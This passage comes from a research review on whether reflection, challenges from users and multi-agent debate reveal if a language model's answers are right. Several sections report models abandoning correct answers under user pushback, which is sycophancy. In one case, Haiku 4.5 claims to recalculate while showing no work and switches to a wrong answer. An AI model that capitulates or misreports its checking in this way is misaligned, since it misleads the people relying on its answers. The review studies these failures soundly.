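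The models also became no better at correcting their errors when the researchers increased the share of training chains containing a successful correction from 0% to 100%. Reinforcement learning produced results similar to those of the first experiment. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 4.6 points in one with 32 billion, but raised the gain from reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

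Even so, when the researchers removed reflection by stopping Qwen3-8B at its first possible answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, though it used 30% fewer tokens.

Reflection may be a better test before the first answer than after it. *FoE* (2026) distinguishes reflections that correct an error from those that only appear to. In a model's first solution to a problem, 67.1% of reflections were real corrections. In later solutions, apparent corrections and refusals to correct became more common than real corrections, and in the last solution almost all the corrections were only apparent. If this pattern is general, the most useful checking happens before an answer starts to repeat.

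### Stop-now accuracy and expected final accuracy

Testing whether further reasoning helps means comparing two probabilities at the same point in a chain of reasoning. Stop-now accuracy is the chance that the model's answer is right if it answers immediately, and expected final accuracy is the chance that its answer will be right if it reasons to the end. Jianghong Zhou, Hao Rong and Chen Lin call these the "commitment" and the "verdict" in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. Stopping improves accuracy only when stop-now accuracy is higher than expected final accuracy.

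Researchers often train classifiers to predict from a partial chain of reasoning whether the final answer will be right. A perfect classifier would output the expected accuracy of the final answer. Even if this forecast stayed level as the chain grew, further reasoning could still be doing harm.

An exact forecast of the final outcome is a martingale. Suppose the forecast is 50%, and the next paragraph of reasoning will either raise it to 80% or lower it to 30%. The rise must have a probability of 0.4 and the fall a probability of 0.6, because 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50. If the average came to 55 instead, the chance of a right final answer would already be 55%, and the forecast of 50% would be wrong. In symbols, if Fₜ is the forecast after step t, then

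E[Fₜ₊₁ | everything written up to step t] = Fₜ.

The forecast already accounts for any damage the model is likely to do to its answer later, so its later changes have no predictable direction, whether further reasoning helps or hurts the answer.

Stop-now accuracy can have one. It tends to rise while a model is solving a problem and to fall if the model is likely to abandon a right answer. When the chain ends, the current answer is the final answer, so the two quantities must be equal. Before then,

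expected final accuracy − stop-now accuracy = expected change in stop-now accuracy from now to the end.

Suppose two chains of reasoning each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer, and this forecast stays at 50% until the last step. Halfway through, the answer the model would give if stopped is right 75% of the time in the first chain and 25% of the time in the second. Stopping then would raise the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points in the first chain and lower it by 25 in the second. The forecast is the same for both, so it can't show which one to stop.

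### How often continuing loses a right answer

Zhou, Rong and Lin measured the gap using the four continuations from each of the 379 points mentioned earlier, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer. To find these points, they copied each MATH-500 reasoning chain every 512 tokens, ended the reasoning in the copy and asked for an answer, while the original chain continued. They used the first point in each chain that gave the right answer, if it came within the first 2,048 tokens.

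The continuations ended with the right answer 96.4% of the time, an average loss of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). The losses came from a small number of problems. Two or more of the four continuations ended without the right answer at only 13 of the 379 points. In a separate run of eight chains for each of 367 problems, ten problems accounted for 40% of the chains that were right early and wrong at the end.

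The researchers used the answer key to choose moments when the model already had the right answer, so further reasoning could only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. The loss of 3.6 points therefore doesn't show that further reasoning lowers accuracy overall. A user can't make that selection, and continuing also gives the model a chance to correct wrong answers.

A false hint that a different answer was correct hardly affected the model's final answer, which was still right 93.6% of the time. The hint had a much larger effect on the current answer, which is the one the model gave if it had to answer at once. That answer was right only 32.2% of the time and matched the hint 64.4% of the time. If the model continued reasoning, it gave the suggested answer only 5.0% of the time. Someone who looked only at the current answer might therefore have stopped the model while that answer was wrong.

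A vaguer statement, that an earlier step contained a mistake, had little effect. With it, the model was right 91.7% of the time if stopped and 95.8% if it continued, compared with 94.8% when it continued without the statement.

In the hint experiment, further reasoning did test the suggested answer, because the model usually then rejected it. But the experiment included only points at which the model had already found the right answer, and its working was still in the context. Rejecting a claim that conflicts with sound working may be much easier than finding a flaw in the working itself, so the experiment can't show how often further reasoning exposes the model's own mistakes.

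### Why accuracy seems to fall in long chains

Accuracy often falls as chains get longer. This can happen even if models never switch from right answers to wrong ones, because they tend to finish easy problems sooner. Suppose four chains are running and three have the right answer, for an accuracy of 75%. If two of those three finish and no answer changes, one right chain and one wrong chain are left, and accuracy among the running chains drops to 50%.

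*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* separates this selection effect from changes in the answers themselves. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy among chains still running between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens on MATH-500.

| Model | Total change | From changed answers | From chains finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
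| R1-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In every case, the continuing chains improved on average. The 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on a second benchmark. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, its continuing chains again seemed to improve, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a decline.

Selection can't explain every reported decline in accuracy. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled the length of the reasoning, adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to finish early. On 60 AIME problems, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached 55.8% accuracy at 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% at 16,000. Both figures cover all 60 problems, but the fall was small and occurred when the model had to continue past the point where it might have stopped.

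The paper's count of changed answers is harder to accept. It lists 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right after 12,000 tokens. That would be a net loss of 55 right answers on 60 problems, which is incompatible with a fall in accuracy of 0.9 percentage points.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, found larger losses in models that reason about images. They read out an answer after every line of a chain of reasoning and calculated that accuracy would have risen by nearly 10 points on average if the model had always stopped at its first right answer. With a similar rule, Zhou, Rong and Lin found a gain of only 1.8 points for their 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for one with 7 billion.

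Such a rule needs the answer key, and using the key can make lucky guesses look like knowledge the model later lost. Suppose a model guesses independently at eight points in a chain of reasoning, the last being its final answer, and each guess has a 50% chance of being right. At least one guess will be right in 99.6% of chains, but the final answer will be right in only 50%. Without the key, no stopping rule could do better than 50%.

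Caldarella and colleagues argue that guessing can't be the main reason chains lose right answers, because it should matter most on multiple-choice questions, yet chains lost a right answer on 11% of those and 24% of free-form questions. Misreading the images was one of the main causes, which may partly explain why the losses were larger than in text-only mathematics. Caldarella and colleagues also read out answers more often, which may have revealed more losses. When Zhou, Rong and Lin took readings every 256 tokens instead of every 512, the number of chains that were right early and wrong at the end rose from five to seven out of 240.

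Zhou, Rong and Lin also tested stopping the model when two successive readings agree, a rule that can work without an answer key. It cut the smaller model's token use by 42% and its accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%, and the larger model's token use by 49% and its accuracy from 77.5% to 61.3%. The test sets were small, with 110 and 80 chains, but the losses are consistent with those Liu and Wang found on MATH-500. None of the 44 practical stopping rules tested on the smaller model improved accuracy while saving tokens.

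These results suggest that a repeated answer partway through a chain is weak evidence on hard mathematics problems, because further reasoning can still correct it. Once a model has written out an answer on its own, further reasoning changes it much less often.

### Predictable changes in belief

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured whether reasoning tends to strengthen a model's first impression on forecasts and contested opinions, which have no answer key when the model is reasoning about them. If a model weighs evidence well, its starting belief shouldn't predict whether its belief will rise or fall. The researchers call it belief entrenchment when a model usually becomes more confident in claims it initially favours and less confident in claims it initially doubts.

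They fit a straight line to many changes in belief:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. With a score of 0.1, a claim that starts at a probability of 0.8 gains, on average, 0.05 more per reasoning step than one that starts at 0.3.

Belief here is measured from what a model writes. GPT-4o read each step and rated the belief expressed there from 0 to 1. Its ratings correlated with those of two human raters at 0.72 and 0.88.

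He et al. tested six models with three types of system prompt on forecasts, debates from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept conference papers. With ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for forum debates. Asking the models to think critically made little difference overall.

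On forecasts, combinations with scores further from zero were less accurate, as measured by Brier score. The researchers didn't establish the same link for paper decisions, possibly because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable, and they couldn't test it on the forum debates, which have no right answers. The score also describes a whole set of questions, so it can't show which individual forecasts to trust.

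A model that never changed its beliefs would score exactly zero, so a score near zero doesn't show that reasoning is a good test. Good reasoning can also produce a positive score. If a model's first estimates are too close to 0.5, reasoning should raise them for likely claims and lower them for unlikely ones, which improves the forecasts. He and colleagues' results on forecasts suggest that this was not the usual pattern. Their six models included DeepSeek-R1, but they did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason.

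### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare how often right and wrong answers survive the same further reasoning, and check whether survival adds anything to agreement. Zhou, Rong and Lin outline the first part of such a design for answers that a model revises over several rounds. The full experiment would have four steps:

1. **Choose the points.** Select points in many chains without looking at how the chains end, and include points at which the current answer is wrong.
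2. **Read the answers.** Stop a copy of each chain and score the answer it gives.
3. **Continue.** Sample many new continuations from each point and record how often they end with the same answer.
4. **Sample afresh.** Spend the same number of tokens on independent answers to the original question and measure their agreement.

Researchers could then compare right and wrong answers that have the same level of agreement. Reflection would test answers if the right ones stayed the same after reflection more often than the wrong ones, but would only confirm what the model already tended to answer if both did so equally often. Prefix consistency comes close to this design, but it mixes chains whose kept text already contains an answer with chains that haven't reached one.

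The experiment would need to cover subjects other than mathematics. It would also need to cover current models, since Zhou, Rong and Lin tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters. The most valuable questions would be those on which a model gives the same answer in every fresh sample, provided some of those answers are wrong. Agreement can't separate right answers from wrong ones there, so any difference in survival between them would be new information.

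## Do correct answers survive a challenge better than wrong ones?

In most tests that compare right and wrong answers, the right ones survive more often when a user asks whether the model is sure or tells it that it is wrong. The difference is often small, and it depends on the model and on what the user writes.

### The FlipFlop experiment

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, ran an early large test called the FlipFlop experiment. They gave ten models questions from seven classification tasks, then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with one of five short messages. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The table shows four of the ten models.

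| Model | First answers right (%) | Right answers changed (%) | Wrong answers changed (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 10.4 | 30.3 | −6.4 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 79.2 | 9.7 | 12.5 | −5.5 |
| Claude 2 | 75.1 | 53.4 | 69.7 | −24.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70.9 | 54.9 | 79.7 | −19.7 |

All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, yet all ten became less accurate, mainly because they had more right answers to lose. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give the exact condition for questions with two possible answers. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the rate at which the model changes right answers, and b the rate at which it changes wrong ones. Accuracy then changes by (1 − a)b − ah, so it rises only if

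b / h > a / (1 − a).

For a challenge to improve its accuracy, a model that is right 90% of the time must change its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of its right ones. GPT-4 needed a ratio of 7.6 but had a ratio of 2.9. Some of the FlipFlop tasks had more than two options, which makes improvement harder because a wrong answer can change to another wrong answer. Tang and Lin had a second AI assistant, described as an expert, dispute the answers of five models, and all five fell short of the required ratio.

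### The same model can resist one challenge and yield to another

In the FlipFlop experiment, models changed 27% of their answers after "Are you sure?" and 57% after "I don't think so, are you sure?" More recent models can also differ in which kind of message affects them. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested four models on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, challenging each answer with a mild question and, separately, with a flat contradiction.

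| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": lost | "Are you sure?": corrected | "You are wrong!": lost | "You are wrong!": corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its right answers after the mild question but fewer than a quarter after the contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost few after the question but 71% after the contradiction. Testing with only one of these messages would therefore have given the wrong ranking of the two models for the other.

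Saadat and Nemzer didn't test how often a model changes its answer when asked again without a challenge, so ordinary variation between samples may account for some of the changes. They also counted only the wrong answers that became right. Others may have changed to different wrong answers, so the counts don't give the share of wrong answers that survived.

### Agreement predicts which answers change

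Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, include the missing control and also measure agreement on the same questions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. Their method, SycoLens, replays a short conversation with a question, an answer the model gave earlier and a request to answer again. In the test version, one sentence of pushback comes before the request. The control is identical except that it omits this sentence. If a model changes 30% of its answers after the pushback and 10% in the control, the effect of the pushback is 20 percentage points.

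They tested eleven closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 replays. One set of questions consisted of 240 short first-person stories, and the model had to judge whether the narrator's action was morally wrong or acceptable. For each story, Huang and Zhang sampled 21 fresh answers and calculated how close they came to an even split:

u = 1 − |2p − 1|,

where p is the share of samples that give one of the two answers. With only two answers, u is twice the gap between agreement and 1, so it contains the same information as agreement.

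| Split of 21 samples | Agreement | u |
|---|---|---|
| 21 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 17 and 4 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 11 and 10 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The researchers counted a question as close to an even split if u was at least 0.35, meaning that at least four of the 21 samples disagreed with the rest. Across ten models, pushback had a larger effect on these questions than on unanimous ones, by 39.7 points when the user was "fairly confident" of the opposite answer and by 36.5 points when the user wrote only "I don't think your answer is right." Drawing fresh samples, without challenging the model, would therefore have identified many of the answers most likely to change.

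Unanimous answers still changed. The user's confident opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of change by 17.5 points on stories where all 21 samples had agreed. In one of these stories, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 judged this acceptable in every sample and again in the control, but called it wrong when the user said they were fairly confident it was wrong. For the three models that this opinion moved most, unanimous stories contributed about half of the total effect because there were so many of them. The opinion did not move Claude Opus 5 at any level of agreement. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later, changed its original answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays.

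As in the smaller study by Saadat and Nemzer, the results depended on the kind of challenge. Huang and Zhang compared messages that asserted the opposite verdict with messages that only disputed the answer. Models ranked similarly within each group of messages, with average correlations of 0.82 and 0.88, but their rankings in one group were almost unrelated to their rankings in the other, with an average correlation of −0.01. A single stability score would therefore miss most of the differences between these models.

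In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using medical, economics and business questions with right answers. They sampled 100 answers per question from each of six open models and 50 from GPT-5.4, then had a simulated user suggest a new option. On average, the models switched to it on 10% to 29% of the questions where all their samples had agreed, depending on the subject, and on 30% to 40% of the others. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 5.5% and 21.9% in economics but 16.6% and 18.1% in medical diagnosis. Because the suggested option was always wrong, no switch could correct an answer. The researchers also did not record whether the answers the models kept were right.

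### An answer sticks once the model has given it

Huang and Zhang's control also shows how much a model's earlier answer influences its next one when nobody objects. Suppose a model judges an action wrong in 80% of fresh samples, but its answer in the conversation is one of the other 20%. If that answer had no influence on the next one, the model would switch to its usual verdict 80% of the time.

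The models switched much less often than independent redraws would have. When the conversation contained one of a model's own minority answers, independent redraws would have changed the verdict about 79% of the time, averaged over nine models, but the models changed it about 33% of the time. When that answer was a bare verdict with no explanation, they still changed it only about 42% of the time.

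The same happened with arithmetic problems. On the longest ones given to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, an answer from a new conversation would have differed from the first answer 27% to 41% of the time. When the models answered again in the same conversation, they changed at most 1.1% of their answers. Getting the same answer twice in one conversation is therefore much weaker evidence of correctness than getting it in two separate conversations, because having given an answer makes a model more likely to repeat it, right or wrong.

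### Corrections and losses in arithmetic

The moral questions have no agreed answers, so they can't be used to test whether right answers survive a challenge better than wrong ones. Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems allow this test because their answers can be checked. In each problem, the model is given a program that updates two counters by simple rules, and it has to say whether one counter will be larger or smaller than a given number after, say, 54 rounds. Huang and Zhang put both right and wrong answers from the same model into the conversation and compared how often pushback changed each kind.

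Directly comparing how often right and wrong answers survive a challenge would be misleading, because right answers are often a model's usual answers, and models tend to return to their usual answers when they switch. Huang and Zhang therefore averaged the results for problems the model usually got right with those for problems it usually got wrong, weighting the two groups equally. If the tendency to return to the usual answer is equally strong in both groups, it cancels out, and the remaining difference is information that agreement doesn't contain.

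The table shows how many percentage points more often pushback changed wrong answers than right ones.

| Model | User asserts the opposite answer | User disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +51.1 | +65.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +34.6 | +6.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +26.2 | +29.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +22.1 | +31.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −16.5 | +4.3 |

Four of the five models kept right answers more often than wrong ones after either message. Haiku 4.5 changed right answers more often than wrong ones when the user asserted the opposite, and the difference between its right and wrong answers after the other message could be due to chance. Only the two older Claude models had at least five problem settings in each group, so the estimates for the other models are less certain.

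The replies suggest why Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 differed. Sonnet 4.6 usually worked the problem out again. After most of the polite challenges, 70% to 91% of its replies contained visible calculations, compared with 15% in the control. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with calculations ended with the right answer. When the user claimed to be certain, only 43% of replies contained visible calculations.

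Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without checking. When its reply to the confident opinion contained no visible calculation, it changed its answer 98% of the time. In one conversation, it correctly answered that the counter would be smaller than 93.5 after 54 rounds; the true value was 87. After the user asserted the opposite, it wrote that it was recalculating carefully, but it showed no steps, gave a value of 94 and switched to "larger".

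Written reasoning can also make a wrong answer harder to correct. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Sonnet 4.6's answers with full derivations, some correct and some containing a planted mistake that led to the wrong result. The correct derivations made the model less likely to abandon right answers. The faulty ones lowered the effect of the two disputing messages by 29 and 41 points compared with a wrong value given without a derivation. Even so, the model corrected the faulty derivations in 57% and 38% of its replies to these messages, and abandoned the correct ones in only 6% and 4%.

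This is the best evidence here that surviving a challenge can add evidence of correctness beyond agreement, but it has two important limits. The questions had only two possible answers, so a user who disputed a wrong answer in effect pointed to the right one. Each model also had at most four problem settings on which all its samples agreed. The experiment therefore can't show whether a challenge exposes self-consistent errors, which resampling misses.

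### Separating the objection from the answer it supplies

When a question has many possible answers, a user can object to one without suggesting another. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, used short factual questions to separate the effect of an objection from the effect of the answer a message contains. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions, 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly. Tran then tried several alternative replies to each answer.

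| Message to the model | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks it to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 |
| Says the answer is wrong, without an alternative | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

After an empty objection, the model abandoned 60% of its right answers and corrected 15% of its wrong ones. Suggesting an answer had a strong effect even when the user did not call the model wrong. Suggesting the right answer corrected 70% of the errors, and suggesting a wrong one overturned 65% of the right answers. The model was therefore only slightly more likely to accept a true suggestion when it was wrong than a false one when it was right. The effect can be more lopsided when the pressure comes from other agents. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) found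 that unanimous wrong peers raised the loss of right answers by 47 points, while unanimous right peers raised corrections by 19.

Asking again had corrected none of the 81 errors, so Tran tried other ways to dislodge them.

- **Repeated requests.** By the tenth turn, asking again had corrected three errors.
- **A fresh chat.** Starting over with the original question corrected none.
- **Permission to abstain.** The model declined to answer 94% of these questions, but also 62% of those it had been getting right. Every answer it still gave was wrong.
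- **The right answer.** Depending on the phrasing, stating it corrected 75% to 95% of the errors.

The model tended to repeat its wrong answers when it was given no new information, but it abandoned most of them as soon as the right answer appeared. Repeating an answer across requests was therefore not a sign of knowledge, or even of strong resistance to correction.

Two details of the design make the first two results less surprising. When Tran asked the model to answer again, he told it not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. Tran also used greedy decoding, so the same question in a fresh chat should nearly always produce the same answer. The experiment doesn't show how often the model would have repeated the 81 errors across random samples, so some may not have been self-consistent errors as Tan and colleagues define them.

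Before running two replications, Tran decided that the original finding would fail for a model if any message without an answer corrected at least 15% of the model's persistent errors. No message did so in tests of Qwen, Llama and Mistral models on four sets of questions. With an alternative grading method, one Llama result was exactly 15%. All these models are open and fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

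A retrieved document can correct a model the way a user who knows the answer can. Tran gave four models one sentence from a document about each question. A sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors, while one that lacked it corrected 2% to 12%. Sentences without the answer also did harm, since only 30% to 78% of previously stable right answers survived them, depending on the model.

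### A classifier that followed persistence

A classifier trained on a model's internal activity might avoid these problems because it could detect whether an answer is right without relying on what the model writes next. Tran trained one to distinguish Qwen2.5-7B's right first answers from its wrong ones, and did not retrain it as the conversation continued.

After the user asked the model to answer again, the classifier's score rose by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 for answers that stayed wrong. It also rose when the model corrected a wrong answer. The score had started to reflect which answer the model kept, even when that answer was false. When the user argued for a wrong answer, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 for the first answers to 0.65 for the second.

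The rise was still 0.32 on questions that the classifier had not seen in training. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise on such questions, but four other models did not reliably show one. The finding is therefore a reason for caution about reusing such a classifier later in a conversation, but it may not apply to language models in general. Tran doesn't claim that the activity the classifier reads causes an answer to persist.

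### When the challenge contains an argument

An argument might give a model a reason to change its answer, which a bare objection does not. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write short arguments for wrong options on exam questions from 57 subjects. They then showed each argument to a model that had just answered the question correctly, without saying that anyone disagreed.

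When challenged with an argument, Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. The length of the argument made little difference on average. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the abandonment rate for every model, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. The wording was the same in both cases, so the extra changes can't reflect better evidence.

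Models gave up 20.9% of their right answers in elementary mathematics but 80.8% in questions about moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest this is because models can verify answers to formal problems, while in the humanities it is easier to make a plausible case for the other side. Sonnet 4.6's recalculations fit this explanation. If it is right, results from mathematics overstate how well right answers survive in other subjects.

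The experiment included only correct first answers, so it can't show whether wrong ones would have survived less often. Changing answers often is clearly a defect here, because every argument supported a wrong option. But a model could change its answers rarely either because it weighs arguments well or because it ignores them.

### Support from a model's other beliefs

Another approach is to look for fragile answers before anyone challenges them. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, propose that a belief is stable if it fits well with the other things a model considers true or possible. A model might give equal probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" while also treating "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway would then be more fragile than its belief about Paris,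 despite the equal probabilities.

Their measure, graded belief stability, is the share of those other claims that leave a belief intact when the model takes them as given:

γ(P) = (number of claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of claims x).

Here, P is the belief, x is a claim the model doesn't reject, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for counting as a belief. If a belief stays above the threshold given 170 of 200 such claims, its graded stability is 0.85. The researchers estimated the probabilities with classifiers applied to the model's internal activity while it processed sentences of the form "Given x, P."

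The test paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different graded stability, then challenged each belief three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The effects were mostly small and uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. Movement included increases as well as decreases in a model's confidence in its first judgement, so the test measured fluctuation in either direction, not just loss of support.

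Graded stability may therefore help predict which beliefs will change, but the experiment didn't compare true beliefs with false ones. A false belief could score highly if it fits well with a model's other errors. Dies and colleagues note that a wrong judgement that resists all counterevidence would be very stable but unreliable.

### What a kept or changed answer shows

As with reflection, a kept answer is better evidence of correctness if the model keeps few of its wrong answers. We can use the rates from the FlipFlop experiment to calculate the chance that a first answer was right, given whether the model kept it after the challenge.

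| Model | Before the challenge | If the model keeps the answer | If the model changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 91% | 72% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 79% | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 71% | 84% | 63% |

PaLM 2 Bison kept nearly all its answers when challenged, right or wrong, so a kept answer was almost no evidence of correctness. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its answers so readily that one it kept was noticeably more likely to be right. Training a model to keep its answers could therefore make it more accurate after a challenge while making each kept answer weaker evidence of correctness.

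For all three models, a first answer that the model later abandoned was still more likely to be right than wrong, so a user who took the change as a sign that the first answer was wrong would usually be mistaken. These figures are averages over several tasks and messages, so they mainly illustrate the calculation and may not apply to a particular conversation.

Whether a change of answer was justified depends on what caused it. Sonnet 4.6 usually changed its answer after new calculations, which mostly led to the correct answer whatever it had answered before. Those changes were justified, and the user's message served as a request to check. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer because the user asserted something, which is capitulation even when the user is right. A rate of change that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones counts both kinds of change the same way.

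The reply provides some evidence about which has occurred, but a promise to recalculate isn't enough, as Haiku 4.5's conversation shows. Huang and Zhang found that when models redid the arithmetic from scratch, the written steps were correct in more than 98% of replies. The errors were in final values that the models gave after the written steps had stopped. A user can therefore check whether the steps reach the new answer.

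A model can also reasonably defer to a user without redoing its work, if the user objects to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a user objects to 60% of its wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. An answer that draws an objection is then wrong 72% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time and the user objects at the same rates, such an answer is wrong only 40% of the time, and the model should usually keep it unless the user offers a reason. In the FlipFlop experiment, the challenger objected to every answer, so the objections carried no information about which answers were wrong, and the best response was to ignore them or check the work.

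## Does agreement reached by debate say more than a vote?

In a multi-agent debate, model instances answer the same question and then raise objections to one another's answers. They often end up agreeing, but their final answers depend on one another, unlike the separately reached answers counted in a vote. Agreement after a debate therefore adds evidence beyond a vote only if the agents are better at recognising right answers than at following common ones.

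### How a debate works

Many later studies follow a form of debate that Du, Li and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes it in four steps:

1. **Answer.** Each agent answers the question alone and gives its reasoning.
2. **Read.** Each agent receives the question again, along with the other agents' latest responses.
3. **Revise.** Each agent writes a new response.
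4. **Vote.** After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

Early studies reported that debate was more accurate than a majority vote without discussion. Choi and colleagues found that some of this advantage may have come from the software that extracts the final answer from each response. They scored Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics with the earlier extraction method, then again after telling the agents to write their final answer in a fixed format.

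| Method | Earlier extraction (%) | Fixed format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.2 | 87.1 |
| Vote without debate | 67.0 | 94.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 75.3 | 88.7 |

Debate scored eight points higher than the vote under the earlier grading method but five points lower under the fixed format. The earlier software marked some correct answers wrong because it failed to find them in the text.

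### A model in which debate is neutral

Choi and colleagues also built a mathematical model to explain why debate might not help. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total. The weights define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. In each round, an agent draws a set of probabilities from this distribution, then draws an answer according to those probabilities. It then reads all the agents' answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

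Suppose three agents each have a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one, so their belief in the right answer is 2/3. On average, two of their three answers are right. The expected belief after one round is therefore

(2 + 2) / (3 + 3) = 2/3.

The actual belief can rise or fall, depending on the answers the agents happen to draw.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
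|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The average of these new beliefs is still 2/3, so the belief is a martingale. But the chance that two agents give the same answer rises from 0.56 before the exchange to 0.59 after it.

A vote after this round is slightly less accurate than a vote before it. The majority of three answers is right 74.1% of the time before the agents exchange answers and 72.4% of the time afterward. The agents' errors are independent at first, so a vote can cancel some of them. Once every agent has read the same answers, an unlucky first round pushes them all toward the same error, which a vote can't cancel.

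In a more extreme example, each agent in every round copies one of the previous round's three answers at random. The group eventually becomes unanimous and stays that way. Random copying favours neither answer, so the unanimous answer is right 67% of the time, compared with 74% for a vote on the first answers.

### When the neutral model applies

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This is true if identical agents all read one another, if each agent reads only its own answers, or if the agents form separate groups of identical members.

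An agent's expected belief in the right answer can change between rounds when agents read only some of the others. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where the middle agent reads both ends but the ends don't read each other. All three start with equal weights of 1 on the right and wrong answers. If only the first agent in the line answers correctly, the three agents' beliefs in the right answer become 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25, in order. In the next round, the first agent's expected belief falls to about 0.48 and the last agent's rises to about 0.28. These changes are predictable, but they move agents towards their neighbours' opinions rather than towards the truth.

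Giving the agents different starting beliefs doesn't necessarily help either. If all the agents read one another and have the same total weight, their pooled belief is still a martingale, even though each agent's own belief may drift.

The most questionable assumption is that an answer counts the same whatever argument comes with it. In a real debate, agents also read each other's reasoning, and a good argument could persuade them more than a bad one, though this has to be tested by experiment.

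### Debate against voting

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven datasets, using five agents running the same model. The table shows average accuracy when every agent reads all the other agents' responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

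Voting had the highest average for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. For Qwen, though, voting's lead comes from a set of 100 arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six datasets, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. For Llama, voting was still about 2.5 points ahead without the arithmetic problems.

Larger models gave similar results. With three GPT-4 agents, a two-round debate scored within one point of the vote on all four datasets. When the Qwen agents had different roles, such as doctor and programmer, debate beat the vote on medical questions, 84.2% to 82.4%. On school mathematics, a team with different roles scored 80.3% with debate and 93.7% with a vote.

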